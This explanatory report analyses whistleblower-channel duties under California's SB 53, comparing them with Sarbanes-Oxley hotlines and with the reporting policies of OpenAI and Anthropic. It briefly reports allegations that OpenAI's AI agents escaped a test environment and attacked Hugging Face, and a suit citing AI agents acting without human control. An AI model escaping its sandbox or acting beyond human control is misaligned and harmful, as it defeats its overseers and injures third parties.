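In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Anyone can make such an accusation by comparing a company's safety framework with what it publishes about a model, but companies do not have to publish anything similar about how they handle employees' reports.

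### Suits under the Unfair Competition Law

The Attorney General could also try to use California's Unfair Competition Law against a developer with no channel. That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of the Labor Code can count as an unlawful practice. The office could ask for an injunction as well as penalties.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta used this law against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different failure. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards, and that in July its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, but the two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a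 community or a considerable number of people).

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That would be a trivial sum for one missing channel, although a court might count each employee or each month as a separate violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

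Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but with more difficulty. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses of violating the law, citing a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An advocacy group would find it very hard to show that a company's lack of a hotline caused such a loss.

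### What outsiders can see

Each of these suits requires somebody to know that the company has broken the rules. A missing channel is the easiest breach to detect, because any covered employee who looks for one will find nothing. When the evaluator's updates stop, she may be the only person who knows. She can't tell whether her report reached the directors, and only the people who compiled the directors' file know whether it is complete.

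The Attorney General's annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, beginning 1 January 2027, will not fill this gap because it covers only reports that reach that office. The office must protect employees' confidentiality and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. If only two or three employees report in a year, the office may have little left to publish.

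The totals will also be hard to interpret. A low total could mean that companies resolved most reports internally, or that employees gave up after receiving a few empty updates. To tell the difference, legislators would need to know how many reports each company received, how many it substantiated and how long it took to respond, but no one has to publish these figures.

The Attorney General can subpoena records, but a company may resist. His office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas about the summer's incidents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. In October, an OpenAI spokesperson had promised to provide information about the attack and the company's response. The state also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could ask whether any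 employee had reported those signs internally, and what happened to those reports.

The office is also trying to get better at judging what employees tell it. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes its plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that the office must be able to understand a warning about bioweapons and test whether it is true. The article also suggests that companies will improve their own policies if the state takes whistleblowing seriously.

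The Attorney General could usefully publish his interpretation of "reasonable internal process," although SB 53 does not direct any agency to write rules for the channel. As of November 2026, neither such guidance nor any enforcement action over a channel appears to be public. In February, Senator Wiener told a conference that it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness.

Independent auditors could check the channel without exposing the people who use it. They could compare the hotline vendor's log with the file the directors received and count the monthly updates. If the log showed nine reports and the file contained seven, the company would have to explain the difference. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts advised California in November to require independent audits of AI models and to license the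 auditors. Those audits would cover models and safety standards, but the state could add the reporting channel.

Auditors can have conflicts of interest. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and recommended protecting contractors and former employees who report. The recommendations CalMatters lists do not include a penalty for failing to run a channel, but legislators can propose new bills from 7 December.

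### Where else an employee can report

An employee who does not trust the company's channel can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The office refers calls to the appropriate government authority, which decides whether to investigate. The Institute points out that SB 53 does not require the hotline to offer anonymity, so on paper the company's channel offers a protection that the hotline does not. But the state has much less reason than the employer to work out who the caller is.

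The Office of Emergency Services also takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, so the mechanism is narrower than Regulatory Oversight suggests when it describes a system for whistleblowers to report AI behavior that "could" cause death or injury. Anyone can use it, including contracted testers who cannot use the internal channel. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

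Employees may also be able to report outside California. New York opened a reporting portal in 2026, and the EU AI Office has an anonymous inbox. Section 1107.1(a) names neither as a protected recipient. Section 1102.5 might cover reports to New York's portal, because it protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", but only if the employee reasonably believes the company has broken a law.

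The internal channel has one clear advantage over these routes in that the company can fix the problem itself. The Institute argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, that the Office of Emergency Services cannot clearly force a company to change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The November suit against OpenAI makes the first point less certain. If a court accepts that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, the Attorney General will have a way to act on some dangers that do not violate the Transparency Act.

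### Other states and the federal bill

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But a state can copy its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports without copying its changes to the Labor Code. New York's RAISE Act does not appear to require an internal channel, though the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some respects, since it covers contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to even one person. Illinois's SB 315 may not give employees a right to report anonymously inside the company.

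The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not require a channel either. Its ban on retaliation would cover people who report to their employer, but unlike SB 53, the act would not require companies to accept anonymous reports, update the people who made them or inform directors.

### Whether federal law could displace the channel

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, which the California Attorney General described as covering "any state law or regulation addressing AI". Congress dropped the proposal that July.

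The Trump administration has continued to pursue a uniform national AI policy, including through an executive order of 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to leave AI unregulated and tell the states to do the same. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override SB 53, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

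The effect of a federal ban on state AI laws would depend on its wording. A ban modelled on the 2025 proposal would probably stop California from enforcing section 1107.1, because that section applies only to AI developers. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, since it covers every industry. Employees would then keep their protection for reporting illegal acts but lose their right to an anonymous channel and their protection for reporting dangers that break no law. A narrower ban on state safety standards for AI models might not affect the channel requirement, and a company seeking to avoid it would have to argue that a rule about employees' reports was a rule about models.

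SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of California's. This option covers only incident reports, so a company that used it would still have to run the channel.

A developer's contract with a federal agency could also narrow the duties, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the contract's terms. If the evaluator reported a danger in a classified military version of the model, and the contract barred the company from sharing information about it with anyone who lacked a security clearance, the company could withhold those details from directors who had no clearance. It would still have to send them the rest of her report and update her each month on anything the contract allowed it to disclose.

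## How Sarbanes-Oxley audit-committee hotlines compare

Many US companies had to set up anonymous reporting channels long before SB 53. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now section 10A(m)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires the audit committee of a listed company to establish procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. An audit committee is a group of independent directors who oversee a company's accounts and outside auditors.

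Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after a series of accounting scandals, the most notorious at Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and inflated its profits for years before it went bankrupt in December 2001. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers* (Moberly, 2006) reports that Enron's executives blocked many employees' complaints, and that the board never saw a signed letter one employee had sent to management and to the board's secretary.

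Moberly, a law professor, contrasts the "anti-retaliation model", which protects employees after they speak, with the "structural model", which requires companies to give them a channel to speak through. Congress used both in Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, and California used both in SB 53. Moberly thought the Sarbanes-Oxley channel improved on earlier ones because it was mandatory and led to independent directors instead of executives. SB 53 also makes the channel mandatory, but doesn't require it to lead to independent directors.

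### How the duty reaches a company

Congress imposed the duty indirectly, by telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company without a suitable audit committee. The SEC did this in April 2003 with Rule 10A-3, and most listed companies had to comply by the end of October 2004.

The current federal rule, *Listing standards relating to audit committees* (eCFR), bars committee members from accepting consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, which rules out its executives. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them, so a chief financial officer accused of fraud cannot block the investigation by withholding money. SB 53 does not guarantee funding for the people who investigate an AI safety report.

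The audit committee must "establish procedures" for complaints "received by the listed issuer", meaning the company. This wording doesn't require a director to read the complaints, so the committee could have an executive, such as the general counsel (the company's top lawyer), read them all first. Moberly's description of a channel that leads directly to independent directors is therefore a generous reading of the law.

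### Why the SEC prescribed no particular procedure

*Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the SEC release that adopted the rule, explains that directors need such a channel because they depend on managers for information, and managers may have little incentive to report their own questionable practices. Employees who notice a problem may keep quiet for fear of reprisal.

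The SEC then declined to specify what the channel should look like. Commenters on its proposal had disagreed. Those who wanted detailed rules were mostly consultants and firms that sold reporting services, although several investor representatives agreed with them. A substantial number of others wanted each committee to design its own procedures. The SEC sided with the second group and rejected a "one-size-fits-all" approach, because a system that suits a multinational with thousands of employees would make little sense at a listed company with a few dozen.

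That argument is much weaker for SB 53. Every company that must run a channel under the law belongs to a group with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and there may be fewer than ten such companies. California could have required them to acknowledge reports within a week, or to use an investigator from outside the team involved, without burdening any small business. The Legislature required only a "reasonable" process, which leaves companies about as much discretion as the SEC did.

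The SEC's rule lets more kinds of employees report than SB 53 does. A few commenters wanted to limit it to employees who work in financial reporting, but the SEC refused because Congress had written "employees" without any such limit. A warehouse clerk who notices false invoices can therefore use the channel, although he is not responsible for the accounts. Under SB 53, a product engineer who discovers that a chatbot's pathogen filter is broken probably has no right to use the internal channel.

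Listed companies also need procedures for complaints from outsiders, such as suppliers and former employees, though only employees are entitled to anonymity. One commenter pointed out that investment funds rarely have employees, because staff at other firms do most of the work. The SEC encouraged the exchanges to consider how far anonymous reporting should extend at these funds. A similar problem arises when AI developers use outside firms to test their models, but California did not include contracted testers in the channel.

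### What companies built

Hotline vendors had asked for detailed rules. Even without them, many listed companies met the anonymity requirement by hiring an outside hotline service, whose staff can take a call without recognizing the caller's voice.

Companies also opened their hotlines to much more than accounting. Sarbanes-Oxley required them to issue a code of ethics for senior financial officers or explain publicly why they had not. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly 2012) describes how regulators later mandated codes of ethics that protect whistleblowers and provide for hotlines. Federal sentencing guidelines gave companies another reason to accept more kinds of reports, because a company convicted of a crime can receive a smaller fine if it had an effective compliance program. Since 1991 the guidelines have called for such a program to include a way to report crimes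 without fear of retribution, and a 2004 revision added that this system may allow anonymous or confidential reports. Companies that had already paid for a hotline also had little reason to turn away reports of theft or harassment.

A hotline that accepts every kind of complaint attracts more reports than an audit committee of part-time directors can read. Suppose a listed AI developer receives 150 in a quarter. Of these, 130 are about colleagues and managers, 14 are about expenses and conflicts of interest, 5 are about accounting, and 1 is a biosecurity evaluator's report of a missing pathogen test. In a common arrangement, the general counsel or chief compliance officer sorts the reports, sends the committee the 5 accounting complaints, and gives it totals for the rest. The directors might see the evaluator's warning only as a count of 1 under "product quality".

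A listed developer that simply adds AI safety to its existing hotline could break California law by handling an evaluator's report like all the others. Sarbanes-Oxley would allow this, but SB 53 requires the company to share the disclosure itself with officers and directors. The company could avoid the problem by asking on the reporting form whether the report concerns a danger to the public from a model or a breach of the company's safety framework, and flagging every "yes" for the quarterly file.

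In 2006, Moberly warned that complaints might overwhelm directors, which he called the "noise" problem. He suggested that the SEC let audit committees have ethics officers or outside firms review complaints first, provided that these reviewers reported to the board and not to executives. The current rule does not require that safeguard. The common arrangement, in which the general counsel reviews complaints first, reduces the noise but lacks the safeguard, because the general counsel usually reports to the chief executive.

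He also worried about "cheating", meaning channels that look sound on paper but do not work. His main remedy was to make companies publish how their systems work, the number and types of complaints they receive, and how they resolve them. He also proposed limited legal protection for companies that could show their channel was effective before any wrongdoing occurred. Neither Rule 10A-3 nor SB 53 includes either idea.

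### The two laws side by side

The comparison below covers what each law requires. A company can do more, and many do.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 and Rule 10A-3 | SB 53, Labor Code section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a channel | Companies listed on a US exchange, with some exceptions | Large frontier developers, listed or not |
| Who owns it | The audit committee, made up of independent directors, sets the procedures | The company, with no particular person or committee in charge |
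| Who may use it | Any employee of the listed company, on any team | Covered employees |
| Subject | Accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Transparency Act |
| Anonymity | Confidential and anonymous | Anonymous |
| Feedback to the reporter | None required | A monthly update |
| How often directors hear | No schedule | At least once each quarter |
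| Accused executives | No specific rule, but executives cannot normally sit on the committee | The company need not share the report with an accused officer or director |
| Notice to staff | None required | A workplace notice or a yearly written one |
| Keeping reports | The procedures must cover retention | No rule |
| Sanction | The exchange must bar the company's shares, after a chance to fix the problem | No specific penalty, though an employee can probably seek a court order |

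The sanctions differ less than they appear to. Delisting would be disastrous for a company, but the exchange must first give it a chance to fix the defect, and a company can hire a hotline vendor within days. An exchange seems very unlikely to remove a major company over a missing hotline.

The duty to self-report may matter more than the threat of delisting. Under the exchanges' rules, a listed company must promptly notify its exchange after an executive officer learns of any material failure to comply, such as the lack of a channel for accounting complaints. A developer without the channel that SB 53 requires has no duty to tell anyone, so an employee would have to notice and be willing to act.

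### Independent directors or monthly updates

SB 53 differs from Sarbanes-Oxley mainly in requiring that the reporter receive updates and in letting management run the channel. Sarbanes-Oxley puts independent directors in charge and gives the reporter no right to a reply.

Suppose the evaluator believes that the chief product officer ordered her team to skip the pathogen test. If she could report through a channel that the audit committee controlled, he would have no say over who investigated him. But she might never learn whether anyone had read her report. After three months of silence, she would not know whether it was being carefully investigated or had been lost, and she would have little new to show the Attorney General.

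Under SB 53 she would have received three updates by then. But a lawyer or compliance officer who answers to the chief executive might have written them after talking to the chief product officer, and they would have told her only what the company chose to share.

Something similar to the second situation happened at Global Crossing, a telecommunications company that collapsed in the same wave of scandals as Enron. In August 2001 a vice president for finance wrote to the company's chief ethics officer alleging improper accounting. The ethics officer seemed like the right person to tell, but the company's top executives never passed the letter to the board or the auditors. The quarterly duty in SB 53 would have made that illegal, but the same people would still have held the letter.

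SB 53's updates help the evaluator more if she mainly fears that a busy compliance office will forget her report, while Sarbanes-Oxley's independent control helps more if she fears that senior executives will suppress it. Executives who want to suppress a report can also write reassuring updates about it.

Companies can fill the gap in Sarbanes-Oxley more easily than the gap in SB 53. Hotline software already has a message box, so an audit committee could promise monthly updates at almost no cost. Putting independent directors in charge of AI safety reports would require executives to give up control of them, and executives would normally have to propose the change.

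Both laws allow a single channel that combines their strengths. The board could put outside directors in charge of safety reports, let every employee use the hotline, and have investigators write to the reporter each month. However, companies choose audit committee members partly for their knowledge of accounting, and those members may not know whether a missing pathogen test is a clerical slip or an emergency. They would need a technical adviser who does not work for the team under investigation. Alternatively, the board could set up a separate safety committee whose members are as independent as the audit committee's.

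### Which AI developers have listed

Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are among the large companies that may have to run a channel under SB 53. All three have been listed for many years, so each must already have an audit-committee channel for accounting complaints. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined them as a listed company in June 2026 with a $75 billion share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

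Read literally, the anonymous route is for employees "of the listed issuer", and people who work at Google or xAI may technically work for a subsidiary. But the parent's accounts include the subsidiary's, so a committee that excluded those people would miss reports about much of what it is supposed to oversee.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so the company must now have an audit-committee channel as well as the one SB 53 requires. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Rule 10A-3 does not exempt controlled companies, so a co-founder who draws a salary from Anthropic cannot normally sit on its audit committee.

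For the first 90 days after its share registration takes effect, a newly listed company needs only one audit committee member who meets the rule's independence test. For the rest of the first year, a majority must meet it. At Anthropic, the 90 days run until about the middle of February 2027. The grace period covers only independence, so the complaint procedures must exist from the start. A company that uses the grace period must disclose this to shareholders and assess whether it harms the committee's ability to act independently, which lets employees check who oversees the hotline.

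The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, elects four of the company's seven directors. If those directors meet Sarbanes-Oxley's independence test, Anthropic could fill its audit committee with people whom neither the founders nor ordinary shareholders chose. It could also let the same people receive AI safety reports, though neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor SB 53 requires this.

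OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. The Brazilian business magazine Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that the company filed for a public offering in June and hoped to list in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027. That date could slip again. In early December, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reported that OpenAI was behind its own sales targets and that investors were worried about its finances.

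The Sarbanes-Oxley hotline duty applies when a company lists its shares, not when it files for an offering. Exchanges cannot list a company that does not comply, so OpenAI must have its procedures ready by its first day of trading. Until then, its staff have no federal right to a channel run by independent directors, and SB 53 is the more important of the two laws for them.

### Whether an AI safety concern counts

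The 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley requirement covers complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, so it does not cover an evaluator's report of a skipped pathogen test. A listed company that threw away such a report would not violate Rule 10A-3, however dangerous the model was. The company's hotline may well accept the report, because most hotlines now accept almost anything, but the rule does not require the audit committee to have a procedure for handling it.

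Some safety failures are also accounting problems. If a company paid an outside laboratory $3 million for pathogen tests that nobody ran, and recorded the payment as a testing cost, any employee could report it to the audit committee's channel as questionable accounting. Employees could also use the channel if the company's lawyers expected to pay $2 billion to settle claims over a cyberattack that its model carried out, while the finance department told the auditors that no significant loss was likely. US accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it.

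A breach of SB 53 will rarely matter to the accounts by itself. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.006% of Anthropic's $16.96 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The evaluator should not present the missing test as an accounting complaint to reach independent directors, because the general counsel would probably reclassify it, which would only delay the evaluator's report.

### What else a listing changes for staff

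A stock market listing gives employees a second set of protections against retaliation. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects people at publicly traded companies who report any of six kinds of wrongdoing, including mail and wire fraud, violations of SEC rules and fraud against shareholders. The report doesn't have to concern accounting. If the company's annual report told investors that it tests every model for biosecurity risks, and the evaluator reasonably believes this is false, her report could qualify. The product engineer's could too, since section 806 protects employees whatever their job. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the section also protects employees of a public company's private contractors, so the contracted tester might be able to use it, though some lower courts have read that decision narrowly.

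It is less clear how far section 806 reaches beyond fraud. Moberly cites another law professor, Robert Vaughn, who argued soon after the act passed that it should cover disclosures about health and safety violations and hidden product risks. But an employee still has to connect the danger to one of the six listed kinds of wrongdoing. If a company tells investors that its model is dangerous and releases it anyway, it has not deceived them about that danger.

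SB 53 and section 806 use the same burden of proof, which section 806 took from an aviation law passed in 2000. Unlike SB 53, section 806 requires an employee to complain first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency that can order the company to reinstate her. She can take the case to federal court if the government has not made a final decision within 180 days.

Moberly had welcomed Sarbanes-Oxley's protections for whistleblowers, but by 2012 he concluded that they had failed those who suffered retaliation, because the officials and judges who applied the law had undermined those protections. He also found that companies and regulators had ignored employees who warned of problems in the mortgage industry before the 2008 financial crisis. Congress responded in 2010 by offering financial rewards for tips about violations of securities law. The SEC can pay a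 whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million.

The timing of SEC whistleblower rewards fits well with SB 53's monthly updates. An employee who reports a securities violation inside the company and then to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of her internal report when the SEC decides who reported first. If the evaluator reported internally on 10 March that the company had made a false statement to investors, she would have until 8 July to go to the SEC. By then the company should have sent her three updates, which is enough to judge whether it is taking her report seriously.

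A listing also makes the quarterly file more sensitive. News that a developer released an untested model could move its share price, so the evaluator and the officers and directors who read the report might have to stop trading until the news is public. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, were allowed to sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, and one who sold after finding a serious hidden danger could be accused of insider trading. A company might therefore want fewer people to read these reports, but SB 53 has no exception for information that could move the share price.

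Finally, once a public benefit corporation is listed, ordinary shareholders can more easily sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. Instead of 2% of its shares, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have cost about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. A pension fund with that many shares could now sue over an ignored safety warning, but it would first have to find out about the warning.

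## The channels OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have built

SB 53 requires large developers to run a reporting channel but does not require them to publish the channel's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on internal reports about AI safety. Neither company presents its policy as a full account of how it complies with section 1107.1(e), and either may have given its staff unpublished procedures. A published policy that omits one of SB 53's duties gives employees less to hold the company to, but the omission does not prove that the company is breaking the law.

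### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports at any hour, in April 2024. The company published rules for reporting in October 2024 and replaced them on 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets more people report than SB 53 does. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, so the product engineer and the contracted tester could both use the Integrity Line. OpenAI asks contractors to take misconduct concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The tester could therefore go straight to the Integrity Line about a test that OpenAI's own staff skipped. Former employees qualify only in the European Union, under a country appendix.

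OpenAI also accepts a much wider range of safety concerns. An employee needs only a good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society, and doesn't have to estimate whether more than 50 people would die. OpenAI's examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards against known misuse, and failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for and guards against severe risks.

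The next steps depend on how the company classifies the report. If it classifies the report as misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy or a danger in the workplace, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days and checks that whoever takes the case has no conflict of interest. It sends the reporter an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells them when it has resolved the matter.

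If OpenAI treats the report as an "AI Safety Concern", its Compliance team reviews it with experts on the subject. They assess whether the right people are making the decision, or have already made it, with enough information. The team may conclude that this is the case, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". It promises to follow up with anonymous reporters and tell them when the review ends, but it sets no deadlines.

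The evaluator's report about the missing pathogen test counts as a safety concern, because OpenAI's list of safety concerns includes skipping a test that the Preparedness Framework requires. It also counts as misconduct if that framework is the one OpenAI follows under the Transparency Act, because skipping the test would then break the law, and OpenAI lists violations of AI safety law as misconduct. If she reports on 10 March and the company closes the case on 3 August, a misconduct report would bring an acknowledgement by about 12 March, an update by 9 April and a message about the outcome in August. A safety concern might bring no response with a set date until August. SB 53 would require about five updates in either case.

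A company that calls its process a review rather than an investigation would probably still have to send monthly updates under section 1107.1(e). The section requires updates on the actions the company has taken as well as the status of its investigation, and examining a report to decide what to do about it is investigating it in the ordinary sense of the word. A court must also construe the act liberally, so it would be unlikely to excuse a company because of the label it chose.

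OpenAI has a sensible reason for the separate procedure. Researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a compliance officer cannot settle that by interviewing witnesses. When the danger breaks no law, it makes sense to send the question to people who understand the model. It makes much less sense when a test was skipped, because the question is then whether the company followed its own written framework. If the framework required the test, the release would break the law even if every senior leader had approved it with full information. OpenAI could avoid the problem by treating any report of a breach of the Preparedness Framework as misconduct.

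### What reaches OpenAI's leaders

OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to sharing reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The company may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct, and it may escalate safety concerns "as appropriate". But SB 53 requires it to share every disclosure covered by section 1107.1(e) with its officers and directors, however minor the Compliance team thinks the disclosure is.

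Reporting to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not substitute for reporting to the business's own directors. OpenAI describes the committee in its policy as part of the company's board, but it belongs to the nonprofit foundation.

The policy also has no special route for reports that accuse a senior executive. The conflict check applies to misconduct cases, and OpenAI doesn't mention one for safety reviews. An evaluator who believes the chief product officer dropped the test can name him, but she can't tell from the policy who would keep her report away from him.

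Under OpenAI's policy, staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first. The policy names the California Attorney General's hotline as a place to report catastrophic safety issues or breaches of the Transparency Act. This covers some of what the notice of rights should contain, but a policy on a website does not by itself satisfy the rules on posting or acknowledgement. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as a type of misconduct, so an employee who gave a journalist the evaluator's report could be reported for misconduct.

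### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Most changes to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* since 2024 have helped people who report concerns. The 2024 version offered feedback only case by case, and only to people who gave their name and contact details, so an anonymous reporter could not expect a reply. It referred complaints about business decisions, including product launches, to the team responsible for the subject, so the launch team might have assessed an employee's complaint that a launch was unsafe.

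The legal department's role has also shrunk. Under the 2024 policy, the legal team both answered employees' questions and was one of the main recipients of reports, which Transformer criticized as a conflict of interest. Compliance now manages the Integrity Line and tracks each report. OpenAI does not say who the Compliance team reports to, and if its head reports to the general counsel, the change may matter less than it seems.

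In 2024, OpenAI prohibited its staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 policy omits that ban. OpenAI now states that it cannot use the hotline's metadata to identify a reporter and that it will respect requests for anonymity. However, the contents of a report can also reveal who wrote it.

OpenAI's old policy banned searching for anonymous reporters, which SB 53 does not expressly forbid. OpenAI may have kept the ban in its employee handbook, or it may regard a search as retaliation, which the 2026 policy defines broadly enough to include singling people out. Even so, an employee who compared the two versions would have good reason to ask what happened to the ban. If OpenAI does not intend to search for reporters, it could restore the sentence without changing its practice.

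OpenAI also changed its description of the reports it protects. In 2024 it promised not to tolerate retaliation even if a concern turned out to be unsubstantiated. It now defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and excludes reports that the person knows to be false. Somebody whose belief is honest but unreasonable does not meet this definition, but is not expressly excluded either. SB 53 treats good faith and reasonable cause as separate standards, while OpenAI's definition combines them. Showing a reasonable belief that something "needs to be further addressed" should be much easier than showing a specific and substantial danger to the public.

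The policy's wider promises matter most to the people SB 53 leaves out. A product engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law relies largely on OpenAI's promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that a company's internal policy does not normally give employees enforceable rights, because employment contracts usually reserve the company's discretion. A company can also revise its policy, as OpenAI did with the ban on identifying reporters.

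### Anthropic's policy and the framework it covers

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it had said that it had a non-public policy and expected to share more soon.

Anthropic's policy is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other misconduct was covered by policies that were not yet public. The policy is written for employees and board members, although AIWI thinks outside research partners and evaluation organizations may also be able to use the channel. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a company that sells hotline software.

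In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the RSP, who was then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. He would understand a report about a missing pathogen test much faster than a human resources manager would. But a report that the company has broken the RSP will often concern his own work, even if the reporter doesn't accuse him. Reports about the officer's behavior went to Anthropic's president, who is also a co-founder.

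Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, the same month it rewrote the RSP. Staff can now raise a concern informally, send a report by email, and choose which senior person receives it. The board now gets quarterly updates instead of the "periodic" ones promised in the earlier version.

The choice of recipient is probably the most useful of these changes for someone who distrusts the Responsible Scaling Officer. How much it helps depends on whether any of the recipients is independent of management. Email and informal conversations are convenient for staff willing to give their names, but an evaluator who wants to stay anonymous still needs the hotline.

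Anthropic's quarterly update comes close to meeting SB 53's timing requirement, but a summary for the board would not be enough, because the law requires developers to give the reports and responses themselves to both officers and directors.

Anthropic does not promise a monthly update in the published text. The text refers to a broader Safety and Compliance policy, which may include that commitment but does not appear to be public.

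A larger mismatch is that Anthropic's published channel is for breaches of the RSP, while SB 53 entitles a covered employee to report a breach of the company's statutory framework, the separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published the day after AIWI's article, describes the RSP as a voluntary policy.

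The compliance framework and the RSP overlap, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, lists different risks for each. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The RSP's thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automation of research and development.

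Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel. It describes the anonymous channel as being for violations of the company's RSP commitments, and the RSP's current thresholds do not include cyberattacks. SB 53 gives covered employees an anonymous way to report, for example, that Anthropic skipped a cyberattack evaluation its compliance framework required. An employee could presumably file that report through NAVEX, and it would be unreasonable for Anthropic to reject it, but the published rules on who receives reports and what the board hears were written for RSP violations.

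Anthropic may have already fixed this in its Safety and Compliance policy. Adding one sentence to the published policy to extend it to the Frontier Compliance Framework and to catastrophic dangers would make the coverage clear to both staff and outsiders.

Anthropic also tells staff that raising an RSP concern internally is legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wanted to know the legal basis for this. A breach of a voluntary policy may not break any law, in which case section 1102.5 would not apply. An employee with such a concern should ask Anthropic to confirm the promise in writing before relying on it.

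### The published policies against the statute

The comparison below covers only what the two companies have published. Anthropic's column describes the February 2026 version.

| SB 53 duty | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let covered employees report anonymously | Yes, and contractors too | Yes, and contractors too | Yes |
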